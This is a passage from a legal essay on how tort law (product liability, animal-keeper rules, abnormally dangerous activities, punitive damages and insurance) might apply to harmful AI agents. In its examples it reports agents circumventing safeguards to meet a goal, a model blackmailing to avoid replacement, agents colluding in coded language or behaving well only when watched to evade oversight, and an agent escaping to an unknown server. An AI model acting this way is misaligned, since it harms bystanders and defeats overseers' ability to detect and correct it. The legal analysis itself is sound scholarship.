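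Rare failures are also hard to find before release, and section 2 counts only foreseeable risks. If an agent fails in one run out of 10,000, a developer that tests it 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. It would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer could truthfully say that the agent passed every test, but a company planning a million runs should know that the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

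### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose customers run the agent one million times and one run in 10,000 fails. If each of these 100 failures does $50,000 of damage, the total is $5 million. The company left out a $2 million safeguard that would have prevented 60 of the failures, and so $3 million of the damage.

Under the risk-utility test the design is defective, because the safeguard would have saved more than it cost. The damages then depend on causation. If an expert can replay the 100 runs and show which 60 injuries the safeguard would have prevented, those 60 victims collect $3 million in total and the other 40 get nothing. If nobody can tell which 60, each victim can argue that the safeguard had a 60 percent chance of preventing her injury. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show only that causation is more likely than not, so all 100 might win, for a total of $5 million. Courts are wary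 of relying on statistics alone, however, and some would refuse to do so.

If the safeguard costs $4 million, it costs more than it saves. The design passes, and the victims bear the whole $5 million themselves.

If the court treats every harmful run as a manufacturing defect, the company owes $5 million at either price. The price is also irrelevant under the pure consumer-expectations test. Ordinary users surely don't expect a heating program to poison their guests, so all 100 victims should win. If users knew and accepted the risk, perhaps none would win.

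| Test | Owed without a $2 million safeguard | Owed without a $4 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | $5 million | $5 million |
| Risk-utility | $3 million to $5 million | Nothing |
| Consumer expectations, unexpected danger | $5 million | $5 million |
| Consumer expectations, accepted danger | Nothing | Nothing |

Strict liability and risk-utility lead a company that cares only about money to the same decision. Under strict liability, the company buys the $2 million safeguard because the 40 remaining injuries cost it $2 million in total, so it spends $4 million instead of $5 million. It doesn't buy the $4 million safeguard, which would bring the total to $6 million, and compensates the victims instead. Under risk-utility, it also buys the cheaper safeguard and rejects the more expensive one. The tests differ in who bears the remaining losses, which fall on the company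 under strict liability and on the victims under risk-utility.

The last row of the table is the worrying one, because a company that owes nothing has no financial reason to buy even the $2 million safeguard. Geistfeld's proposal might avoid this result, since it concerns warnings about inherent dangers, and a danger the company could cheaply reduce may not be inherent.

### Human design and the machine's own judgment

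In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha sorts AI failures by where the decision came from. Automated AI follows coded instructions, like a thermostat set to start cooling at 75 degrees. Its victims can trace their injuries to a human design, so ordinary product and negligence law is sufficient. Autonomous AI learns from data and chooses its own means, and Shrestha argues that humans have influenced its decisions but have not designed them.

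A court would therefore first decide whether the AI's own judgment caused the harm. If so, it would weigh how foreseeable the harm was, what precautions the manufacturer and the user took, how long each had controlled and trained the system, and what was customary in that industry and place. Shrestha imagines an AI physician that gives a comatose patient a fatal overdose after 20 years at the same hospital. The manufacturer has updated it only once, ten years before the overdose. Most of the factors point to the hospital, which had trained the system all that time and could have required a doctor to approve unusual doses. If the overdose had come a few weeks after delivery, the time factor would point to the manufacturer.

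This approach addresses what a system learns after the sale, which the defect tests handle badly. Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay began posting racist tweets in 2016 largely because users taught it to. But the division between design and judgment fails in one of Shrestha's own examples, where both caused the damage. Students in a robotics contest programmed robots to collect more robotic sheep than their rivals. One robot penned a single sheep, shut the gate and began wrecking the other robots. Shrestha treats this as independent judgment, and the behavior was certainly not in the code. But the students chose a goal that rewarded beating the other robots and didn't limit how a robot could do it. A penalty for hitting another robot would have been a reasonable alternative design.

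The proposal is also out of date. Shrestha expected autonomous AI to be so rare that most cases would end at the first step, but agents built on language models are now common, and nearly all of them would count as autonomous. The time factor also suits these agents poorly. If a model's weights change only when the developer updates it, a customer can use it for 20 years without teaching it anything.

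The first step would also give developers a reason to emphasize how independent their products are, since a finding of independent judgment takes the case out of strict product liability. California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. Developers may also not want to make that argument. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous misaligned behavior as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that admitted releasing something it could not control would risk punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish the defendant.

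### Broken systems and wrong goals

The manufacturing and design categories separate one-off flaws from shared ones, but don't distinguish a system that malfunctions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose two AI agents that control heating each poison 100 people in a million runs, causing $5 million of damage. One misreads its air sensor, while the other reads the sensor correctly but turns off the fan to lower the gas bill. Both have design flaws, and a jury applying the risk-utility test would start with the same figures for each.

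The difference appears when someone adds a safeguard. Suppose the company can install a $2 million lock that prevents the agent from turning off the fan. If the agent misreads its sensor, the lock prevents 60 of the 100 poisonings, as before. If the agent is trying to lower the bill, it may slow the fan to a crawl or close the vent instead. If it does this often enough, the lock prevents only 30 poisonings.

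Those 30 are worth $1.5 million, less than the lock costs, so the company may leave the lock out and the design still passes. Even if the lock were nearly free, each victim could show only a 30 percent chance that it would have saved her, and without a way to replay the runs she would probably fail to prove causation. A design defect therefore becomes harder to prove as an agent gets better at getting around safeguards.

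A victim in a consumer-expectations state can avoid this problem because she does not need to show an alternative design. The 1998 Restatement offers a much narrower exception. Ramakrishnan notes that its commentary allows for liability without an alternative design for very dangerous products with little social value. An agent that reliably cuts the gas bills of a million households would not qualify.

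## Wild animals and animals known to be vicious

Product liability depends on a defect, so it is hard to apply to an AI agent that works well but still does harm. A wolf that bites a visitor has no defect either, and animal law instead bases liability on what the animal tends to do and whether its keeper knew. Lawyers have suggested animal law as a model for robots and AI since at least 2009.

### Wolves and dogs at common law

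The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm that results from the dangers typical of its kind. The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale wrote that the owner "must, at his peril, keep them up safe from doing hurt", and a Missouri court quoted him in 1857, according to vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016). The keeper is liable even if the animal seemed tame. In an English case from 1957, a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which ran at the dog, knocked over a booth and injured the performer inside. The judge thought the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow but still held the circus liable.

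Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes anyone who owns or possesses a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. It defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.

The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only with scienter, which means knowing that this particular animal has a dangerous tendency. Section 23 also covers an owner or possessor who had reason to know of the tendency, and it requires that the tendency be abnormal for the animal's category and cause the harm. Otherwise the victim has at most a negligence claim.

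The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, illustrates the difference between wild and domestic animals with a pet called Fang, who escapes and kills two of a neighbor's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, his owner must pay even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbor may get nothing without evidence that Fang had been violent before.

People often call this the "one free bite" rule. The name is misleading, because a dog that growls and lunges at strangers has shown that it is dangerous without biting anyone. The keeper need not have seen this behaviour. Mulheron (2016) explains in *Liability for animals* that English courts accepted hearsay as a source of the keeper's knowledge, and also counted what an employee or relative in charge of the animal knew. In one case, a father was strictly liable because of what his nine-year-old daughter knew about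 the animal.

English victims who have to rely on negligence usually lose. A 175-pound Great Dane bounded into a man running beside a river in Leeds, and he fell down the bank and badly broke his ankle. He lost his negligence claim in 2009 because the dog had never done worse than bark at people from a few meters away. An infant bitten more than 100 times by seven Jack Russell terriers did win, although experts knew of no similar attack by the breed. The owner knew that the terriers roamed and scavenged together, and the court found that a pack posed a real risk to a small child.

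For almost two decades, New York didn't allow even the negligence claim in most cases. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a carpenter pinned by a bull in a barn lost his case because the bull had never threatened anyone before. The state's highest court abandoned that position in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). It held that Flanders, a mail carrier bitten by a dog while delivering a package, could sue the owners for negligence as well as under strict liability. It also revived her strict liability claim, because other postal workers had described the dog snarling and throwing itself at a window, and a jury could infer that the owners knew about this behavior. Many other states, including California, have gone further with statutes that make owners liable even for a dog's first bite.

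### Why the law sorts by species

Wolves are commonly known to be dangerous, so someone injured by a wolf does not have to prove that the particular wolf was dangerous. Its keeper cannot escape liability by proving that it was an exception, because the law irrebuttably presumes that the keeper knew of the danger. Someone injured by a dog does need evidence about that particular dog, because most dogs never hurt anyone and an owner can infer little about the danger from the species alone.

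The division between wild and domestic animals can be odd. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a camel at a London zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The court classed camels as domestic because people in other countries use them to carry loads, and the zoo won because it did not know of any earlier bite by this camel. Mulheron lists bees as domestic and zebras as wild under the same rules.

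*The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) discusses two further reasons for treating wild animals differently. One is that courts find it hard to judge whether somebody should have kept a wolf at all. Strict liability leaves that decision to the keeper, who has to weigh the benefit of keeping the wolf against the cost of compensating anyone it injures. The other is fairness, since a few people keep wolves and everybody else bears the danger, whereas dog owners impose small risks on one another.

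Fairness also explains why farmers have an exemption. Bulls and stallions are more dangerous than other members of their species, but the previous Restatement said that people who keep them do not introduce an unusual danger, because the risk is a customary part of farming.

Suppose a visitor trips over Fang the wolf, who is asleep in the hall, and breaks her wrist. She could have tripped over a sleeping Labrador in the same way, so she must prove that Fang's keeper was negligent. The previous Restatement, which Simons quotes, has a similar example. The keeper of a tame bear is strictly liable if it mauls someone, but if the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, a careful driver who hits it must prove negligence. If the visitor had tripped while running away from Fang, strict liability would probably apply, because panic is a typical result of meeting a wolf.

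This rule distinguishes between the two heating agents, which the tests for product defects treat alike. If the typical danger of goal-directed AI is that it finds harmful ways to reach its goals, then the agent that turned off the fan to cut the gas bill is like a wolf that bites someone, while the agent that misread its air sensor is more like the sleeping wolf. Strict liability would cover only the people poisoned by the first agent. Those poisoned by the second could still bring claims under negligence and product law, but they might reasonably object that carbon monoxide is equally harmful in both cases.

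### The Animals Act and the main defenses

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules on strict liability. A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. (The head of a household also counts as the keeper of an animal belonging to a child under 16.) Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it meets two conditions:

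- People do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands.
- Its fully grown animals are likely, unless restrained, to cause severe damage, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe.

An English court later held that camels meet both conditions. The words "any damage" seem to give the visitor who trips over a sleeping wolf a better claim in England than in the United States.

For every other animal, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable if all three of these are true:

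- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or the damage was likely to be severe if it did.
- The reason was a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or normally has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of that characteristic.

*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) depended on the phrase "particular circumstances". Three horses took fright, escaped from their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The horses were not unusual, since any horse may bolt when badly frightened. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three votes to two that the owners were strictly liable, because bolting is normal for horses only in particular circumstances and the owners knew horses do it.

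A keeper has a defense under the Act if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Trespassers also usually cannot claim, unless the keeper had unreasonably put the animal there as a guard. If the victim was partly at fault, the court reduces the damages.

American law also reduces damages when the victim was careless, and section 24 of the Restatement removes strict liability when the victim approached the animal to get some benefit from it, as a veterinarian does. An AI developer could use the section 24 rule against its customers. The homeowner might have to prove negligence because he subscribed to the heating agent for its benefits, but the poisoned friend, who did not subscribe, would not have to. Unlike product law, animal law would therefore protect bystanders better than customers.

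Sections 22 and 23 cover only physical harm. A person whose savings an agent steals could not use either of them.

### Is a frontier model a wolf or a dog?

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that the law treat robots much like domestic animals. Scherer suggested in 2016 that autonomous weapons and other especially risky AI systems might count as wild, and systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record as domestic. By 2018, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, he preferred rules from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Pearson's *Whodunit?* quotes him calling strict liability "too blunt an instrument" for systems that keep learning.

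Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are hard to classify. Pearson thinks it is unjustified to treat mainstream models as wild animals because they look far less threatening than a bear, many developers work hard on safety, and a model will not break out of a computer and attack the neighbor's toddler ("at least, not yet").

Safety work is a weaker argument against classing AI models as wild animals than it looks. Section 22 asks what the animal is likely to do unless restrained, so a wolf in a strong cage is still a wild animal. Filters and monitoring software are a kind of cage. Safety training is harder to classify because it changes how the model itself tends to behave. A developer could call that domestication, but it may be more like taming a single wolf, which the law ignores, and people keep finding ways to get models to disregard their training. OpenAI's agents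 did break out before the Hugging Face attack, although they attacked computers, not people. Section 22 requires a likelihood of personal injury, and a court might well find that nobody has yet shown this for frontier models in general.

It also matters whom the court regards as the keeper. If the developer is the keeper, frontier AI is an unusual danger that the few companies developing it impose on everyone else. If each user is a keeper, keeping a frontier model is about as ordinary as keeping a dog.

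A third possibility, worse for victims, is that all frontier models have some dangerous tendencies but courts come to see those tendencies as a normal part of doing business. The law would then treat the models like bulls. Section 22 would not apply because people commonly keep them, and section 23 would not apply because the danger is normal for the category. Victims would have to prove negligence even when the danger was most widely known.

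### What counts as the first bite

Treating a model as a dog raises the question of when its developer knows enough about the danger to be strictly liable. Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, argues for applying animal law, particularly the rules on dogs, to AI because businesses could then predict their liability and courts could draw on existing precedent. According to Pearson, Nichols would treat the developer as the owner and allow it one incident before strict liability begins.

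Nichols admits that AI harms are harder to categorize than dog bites. This is a serious problem because scienter covers only the kind of harm that the known tendency makes likely. If a heating agent has sent a customer a false bill, its developer does not yet know that the agent will turn off ventilation fans. But a court could describe the tendency more broadly, as a tendency to lower costs by any means, and the false bill might then be enough to show that the developer knew of it.

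A failed safety evaluation should generally count as a first bite. Scienter requires knowledge of a tendency, not an earlier victim, and the evidence in *Flanders* was about snarling. An engineer who reads the test results knows about the tendency on the company's behalf, much as the nine-year-old girl did on her father's. The same goes for what happens in training. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, mentions an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although no prompt had asked for it. If Alibaba had released that agent unchanged, it could hardly have described the next such episode as a surprise. (The rule does give developers a reason not to test, a problem that also arises with the duty to control a dangerous person.)

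Developers have two reasonable replies. One is that evaluators deliberately provoke a model, and a dog that bites someone who is beating it has not been shown to be vicious. In an Anthropic experiment that Krook cites, an AI system threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail offered a way to avoid being replaced. How much such a result proves depends on how likely the model is to meet similar circumstances in real use, where companies do replace their software and agents do read office email.

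The other reply is that competing models fail the same test. This could be a good defense in the United States, since section 23 requires a tendency abnormal for the category, but it would work less well under the Animals Act. A model that resorts to blackmail only when someone is about to replace it resembles a horse that bolts only when frightened, and after *Mirvahedy* it is no defense that other horses do the same.

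### Copies and new versions

A dog's past behavior is evidence about that dog alone, but copies of a model have the same weights, so a poisoning in one house is evidence about the copy in every other house. Once the developer learns of the poisoning, it has scienter (knowledge of the dangerous tendency) for every copy.

But copying also multiplies the "free bites", the injuries that happen before the developer knows the agent is dangerous. Suppose the heating agent poisons one person a day for 100 days, causing each $50,000 of damage, and the first report takes ten days to reach the developer. The first ten victims, who lose $500,000 in total, must prove negligence. The other 90 could claim $4.5 million under strict liability, although a sensible developer would withdraw the agent on the tenth day and prevent their injuries. Under the rule for wild animals, the developer would be strictly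 liable to every victim from the first day.

The analogy is harder to apply to new versions of a model. In law, a dog's bites do not give its owner notice that her puppies are dangerous. But a developer that makes small changes to an existing model and gives it a new number has something more like the same dog after a few obedience lessons, and the developer still knows about the earlier bites. If it trains a new model from scratch by similar methods, the closest comparison is with a breed. Maryland's highest court classified dogs by breed in 2012, when it held that a pit bull's victim need only prove that the owner knew the dog was a pit bull. Two years later the legislature replaced that rule with a rebuttable presumption, for dogs of every breed, that the owner knew or should have known of the danger.

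A similar presumption would suit AI. A court could presume that a new version of a system shares its predecessor's known tendencies until the developer produces test results showing otherwise.

A model's good record should not carry over to its successor so easily. Mulheron describes an English cow that farmers had separated from her calves twice before without trouble. After the third separation she climbed a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and wandered onto a road, where a car hit her and a passenger died. The farmer was not negligent, because nobody could have expected a cow to do that. A more capable model may also get past barriers that held the previous one. Its developer would have a weaker excuse than the farmer, because the developer set out to make the new model more capable.

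### Who keeps an escaped agent

Krook proposes adapting the Animals Act into a new law on AI agents. He compares releasing an agent to letting loose a wild animal and would treat the user as its keeper. The user would be strictly liable after losing control of an agent known to be dangerous, such as one that lacks safeguards or has shown criminal behavior. He worries that misalignment may be random and sporadic, because a user whose agent had never misbehaved would have no reason to think it dangerous and so would not be liable.

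That worry is justified if the agent is like a dog. The homeowner whose heating agent fails once in 10,000 runs could watch it for years without seeing a failure. But under section 2(1) of the Act, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it causes even if they know nothing about the animal. Krook's version combines the two branches of the Act by asking whether the user knew that the agent belonged to a "dangerous species". Parliament could instead list the kinds of agent that count as dangerous, as it already lists the wild animals that people need a license to keep. The keeper of a listed agent would then be liable even for its first failure.

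Treating the user as the keeper is harder to defend. Pearson points out that people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can recognize a violent one, whereas an older person may not notice when a chatbot invents facts. He would protect users from liability for mere negligence, with exceptions for experts, for people who use an obviously dangerous model and for anyone whose use of the same model has already led to similar harm. He also doubts that developers resemble dog owners, because an AI model does nothing until a user starts it.

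The Act partly avoids this choice because an animal can have more than one keeper. A company that runs a model on its own servers and can shut it down looks like an owner, while the customer directing the agent looks more like someone walking the owner's dog. Both could be liable. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is closer to a breeder who has sold the dog.

Under the Act, someone who loses an animal also remains its keeper until another person becomes one. If an AI law included the same rule, a company whose agent had moved itself to an unknown server would still be responsible for what the agent did there.

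### Objections to the comparison

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the animal comparison and argues for treating AI systems as agents whose human principals are responsible for them. She says that distinguishing wild from domestic AI adds nothing, since both categories will most likely lead to strict liability. However, the distinction may decide the case for the first victim of an animal whose dangerous tendency was unknown. A wolf's keeper is liable even then, but a dog's owner may owe nothing, as was generally the case in New York until 2025.

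Lior also considers the sorting arbitrary. People cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions, and in one sense all AI is domesticated, because humans programmed and trained it for a task. Judges could classify wolves without examining their brains, because people had centuries of experience with wolves. For a new model, judges would have only a few months of use and some test results, which might not support a firm classification. Lior would expect the same trouble finding a "vicious propensity" in an AI system.

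Her more basic objection is that people create AI for human purposes, whereas animals have needs and desires of their own that make them unpredictable. This describes ordinary programs well, but it describes misaligned AI less accurately, since misaligned AI by definition does not stick to those purposes. Developers have far more influence over a model than a keeper has over a wolf, but that is hardly a reason to hold them to a lower standard. That influence does suggest that animal law is incomplete, since it imposes strict liability on an animal's keeper but not on its breeder.

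Animals also cannot follow detailed instructions. A user can tell an agent to lower the gas bill "whatever it takes", and those words may be part of the reason that it turned off the fan. Setting a dog on a neighbor is an intentional tort, but animal law offers little guidance on someone who gives a lawful but reckless instruction and leaves the agent to work out the details. Courts have dealt with that situation much more often in cases against employers.

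Finally, AI agents may be able to hide dangerous tendencies from their keepers, which dogs seldom do. Krook cites research on agents that collude in coded language to avoid human oversight. An agent that behaves well whenever somebody is watching will have a clean record, leaving its victims without the proof of scienter that the dog rule requires. The wolf rule avoids this problem because it makes the keeper liable regardless of the record.

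## Whether building frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

The strict rule for dangerous animals has a counterpart for dangerous activities. In 1860 a mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir near Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The contractors found disused shafts under the site but did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water broke through and flooded the mine. Rylands had hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay damages. Justice Blackburn quoted Hale's remark that the owner of a dangerous beast must keep it in "at his peril", and applied the same principle to anything a person brings onto his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes. The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), although Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

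American courts turned this into a rule about activities. A firm that blasts rock for a new road must pay if debris hits a house, and so must a company whose explosives store blows up, however careful they were. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It poses a foreseeable risk of physical harm that remains highly significant even if everyone involved takes reasonable care.
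- It is not in common usage.

A chemical spill near Chicago illustrates the first condition. In 1979, acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, leaked from a railroad tank car, and the railroad sued the manufacturer that had shipped it for the cleanup costs. Judge Richard Posner ruled in 1990 that strict liability did not apply, because properly maintained tank cars seldom leak. Blasting is different because rock sometimes flies the wrong way even when the crew does the job well.

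### Training a model and selling access to it

Misalignment fits the first condition better than misuse does, because an agent may pursue a harmful goal even when its developer and user have both been careful. The danger from misuse would not remain if everyone took reasonable care, since nobody would then use a model to attack a power grid. Courts have reasoned this way about guns. Ramakrishnan notes that they generally refuse to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous items, because the danger comes from improper use rather than from the sale.

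It is harder to show that the remaining risk is highly significant. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They would struggle to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. But the statement gives no estimate of how much risk remains after a developer takes every reasonable precaution.

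*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) responds to the attack on Hugging Face by arguing that the doctrine is ready to use, since safeguards on such models will always be imperfect. The attack is a weak example for this argument because Porcaro writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, so the incident looks more like a badly maintained tank car than like blasting. He also concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money.

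Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training easily meets the second condition, that the activity be uncommon. But a model in training rarely affects anyone outside the company unless it escapes or someone tests it carelessly. Most harm will come after release, when companies sell access and agents work in people's homes and offices.

By then, more than a billion people are using AI, so a court may well say that the activity is in common usage. The commentary to section 20 reasons this way about electricity: even if only one company runs the wires in a town, the activity is common because the wires reach nearly every home. A victim could reply that everyone drives through tunnels made by blasting, yet courts still treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. Electricity seems the closer comparison, because people use AI continually and directly, whereas drivers have no contact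 with the blasting. It might help the victim if the court defined the activity more narrowly, as running models that can carry out major cyberattacks, which is still fairly uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects even that argument to weaken as more developers build such models.

A company that sells access to a model has more control than a gun seller. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession. This would protect a developer that posts its model's weights online. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is more like a firm that sets off explosives at a customer's request.

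### Weil's argument

Weil's first premise is that known precautions are not enough. He says that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer may follow the industry's best practices and still release something dangerous. In his view, the responsible choice may be to wait until safety techniques improve.

His second premise is that courts applying negligence law seldom examine that choice, just as they seldom ask whether a car trip was worth the danger to others. Under strict liability, a driver would have to pay for any injury he caused on the way, which would give him a reason to consider whether to make the trip. A developer would likewise have a reason to consider whether to release a model at all. In a negligence case, a victim who shows that the developer skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented her injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace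 how the model reached its decision.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find that merely engaging in an activity is negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that social norms excuse taking a longer drive for the view, but not releasing a dangerous AI system. Courts also relax the rules on causation when negligence is clear. In 1998, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could find that the act caused it.

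These precedents show that Weil overstates the limits of negligence. But the Pennsylvania case concerned a drug that nobody should take, whereas millions of people get some benefit from a frontier model. A jury would have to find that releasing the model was unreasonable despite those benefits, and a company that had done all the standard tests would have a decent chance of winning.

The third premise is that the worst harms cannot be compensated. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster would bankrupt the company responsible. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the largest current insurance policies, at around $10 billion, would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. This premise counts against relying on strict liability alone, because winning a lawsuit against a company with no money left does not help a victim.

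Some critics think strict liability would cover too much. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that an AI treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses and harms. Weil's proposal partly avoids this objection because it covers only frontier systems, which excludes most AI treadmills. But the same frontier model might be used both to plan workouts and to operate a demolition robot.

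### Damages for near misses

Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also use them to charge companies for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage, and the way it happened shows that deploying the agent carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is

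1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million.

The company would pay $1 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

The $10 million award is correct only if the company could expect about one such incident per deployment. If just one deployment in ten led to an incident, each award would have to be $100 million for companies to pay for the whole risk on average. Punitive damages also require that the catastrophe be too big to insure. A $100 billion loss is above the $10 billion limit Weil mentioned on AXRP, but his original paper set the limit at $1 trillion, which would rule out punitive damages in this example.

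Near misses also have to be fairly frequent. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, they can deter harms of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the maximum falls to $100 billion.

Weil would award more punitive damages when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. He applies this to his drug trial example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), adding that the AI also deceives a weaker AI system assigned to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If the deployment carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $2 billion. An agent that misread an air sensor might injure just as many people without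 revealing any such risk.

Existing law restricts punitive awards. Weil acknowledges that courts require malice or recklessness and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. A legislature could drop the first requirement but not the limit on size, which comes from the Constitution. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be valid, and the two examples here have ratios of 10 to 1 and 200 to 1. The Court has sometimes taken into account harm that might have happened. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, who would include most victims of an AI catastrophe.

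Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil expects experts for each side to give competing figures, and thinks rough estimates are good enough if they are not consistently too high or too low. He points out that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make a similar estimate before anything has gone wrong. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also discusses putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

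### Benefits, misuse and evidence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose these answers earn the developer $2 million, bring other people $10 million in benefits, and lead to $5 million of injuries. Society is $7 million better off, but under strict liability the developer loses $3 million, so it will make the model refuse to answer. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if answering was reasonable.

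Weil prefers to reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan responds that a developer could take the grant and still make its model refuse the question. He is right that a general subsidy would not change that decision. The objection is much weaker for misaligned behavior, because nobody benefits when a model coerces people into a drug trial. Ramakrishnan accepts that limiting strict liability to clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem.

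He also objects to making developers liable for what other people do with their models. It seems absurd, for example, to hold a developer liable because its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to hack and robbed somebody's crypto wallet. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities would exclude that case, but courts would then have to decide which capabilities qualify. Attacking infrastructure without human help surely would, finding flaws in sophisticated code might, and finding them in simple code probably would not. Ramakrishnan thinks judges could draw this line only by weighing risks against benefits, which they already do in negligence cases.

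The last objection concerns evidence. Any kind of liability discourages a company from looking for dangers, since its test results may be shown to a jury. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested strict liability for certain risks as a possible remedy, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. By 2026 Ramakrishnan doubted that it would help much. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and the company would still benefit from hiding which model caused the harm. It could do that by publishing the weights, because it would then have no logs of how people used them. Under negligence, releasing the weights recklessly would at least count against the company.

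Weil's punitive damages might make this worse, because a developer that estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would have written down the number that plaintiffs need. His proposal for compulsory insurance would help offset this, because an insurer is likely to ask for test results before it sells a policy.

### Companies that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the company. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent without precautions, and the developer can choose among three levels of safety. The table adds the cost of each level to the developer's expected loss, counting at most $5 billion for a catastrophe because that is all the developer has. The last column applies if a court would find the advanced level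 reasonable.

| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

A company that cares only about money chooses basic safety under strict liability. Under negligence it chooses advanced safety, because that level protects it from lawsuits, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better here. But comprehensive safety would be best for society, since it costs $150 million more than advanced safety and prevents another $800 million in expected harm. Neither rule makes it worthwhile for the company. Even with no precautions the company expects to lose only $100 million, so no rule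 that puts only its $5 billion at risk could persuade it to spend $200 million on comprehensive safety.

Weil proposes requiring developers to buy insurance that increases with the danger of their models. In this example, $10 billion of cover, priced at the expected loss, would make advanced safety the cheapest choice under strict liability. Full cover of $200 billion would make comprehensive safety the cheapest, but no insurer sells a policy that large. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that insurers may be unable to price risks this uncertain.

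*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise based on the liability rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap that insurers could cover. The paper defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make reactors safe, while nobody knows how to do that for highly capable AI. He wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they have a reason to learn how to make such systems safe.

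The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. This would settle the argument over common usage and cover models that a company never sells. The bill applies to harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer is most likely to run out of money in these cases, yet the bill does not require insurance. It also leaves to existing law the smaller incidents that Weil's plan depends on.

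### Centerpiece or gap-filler

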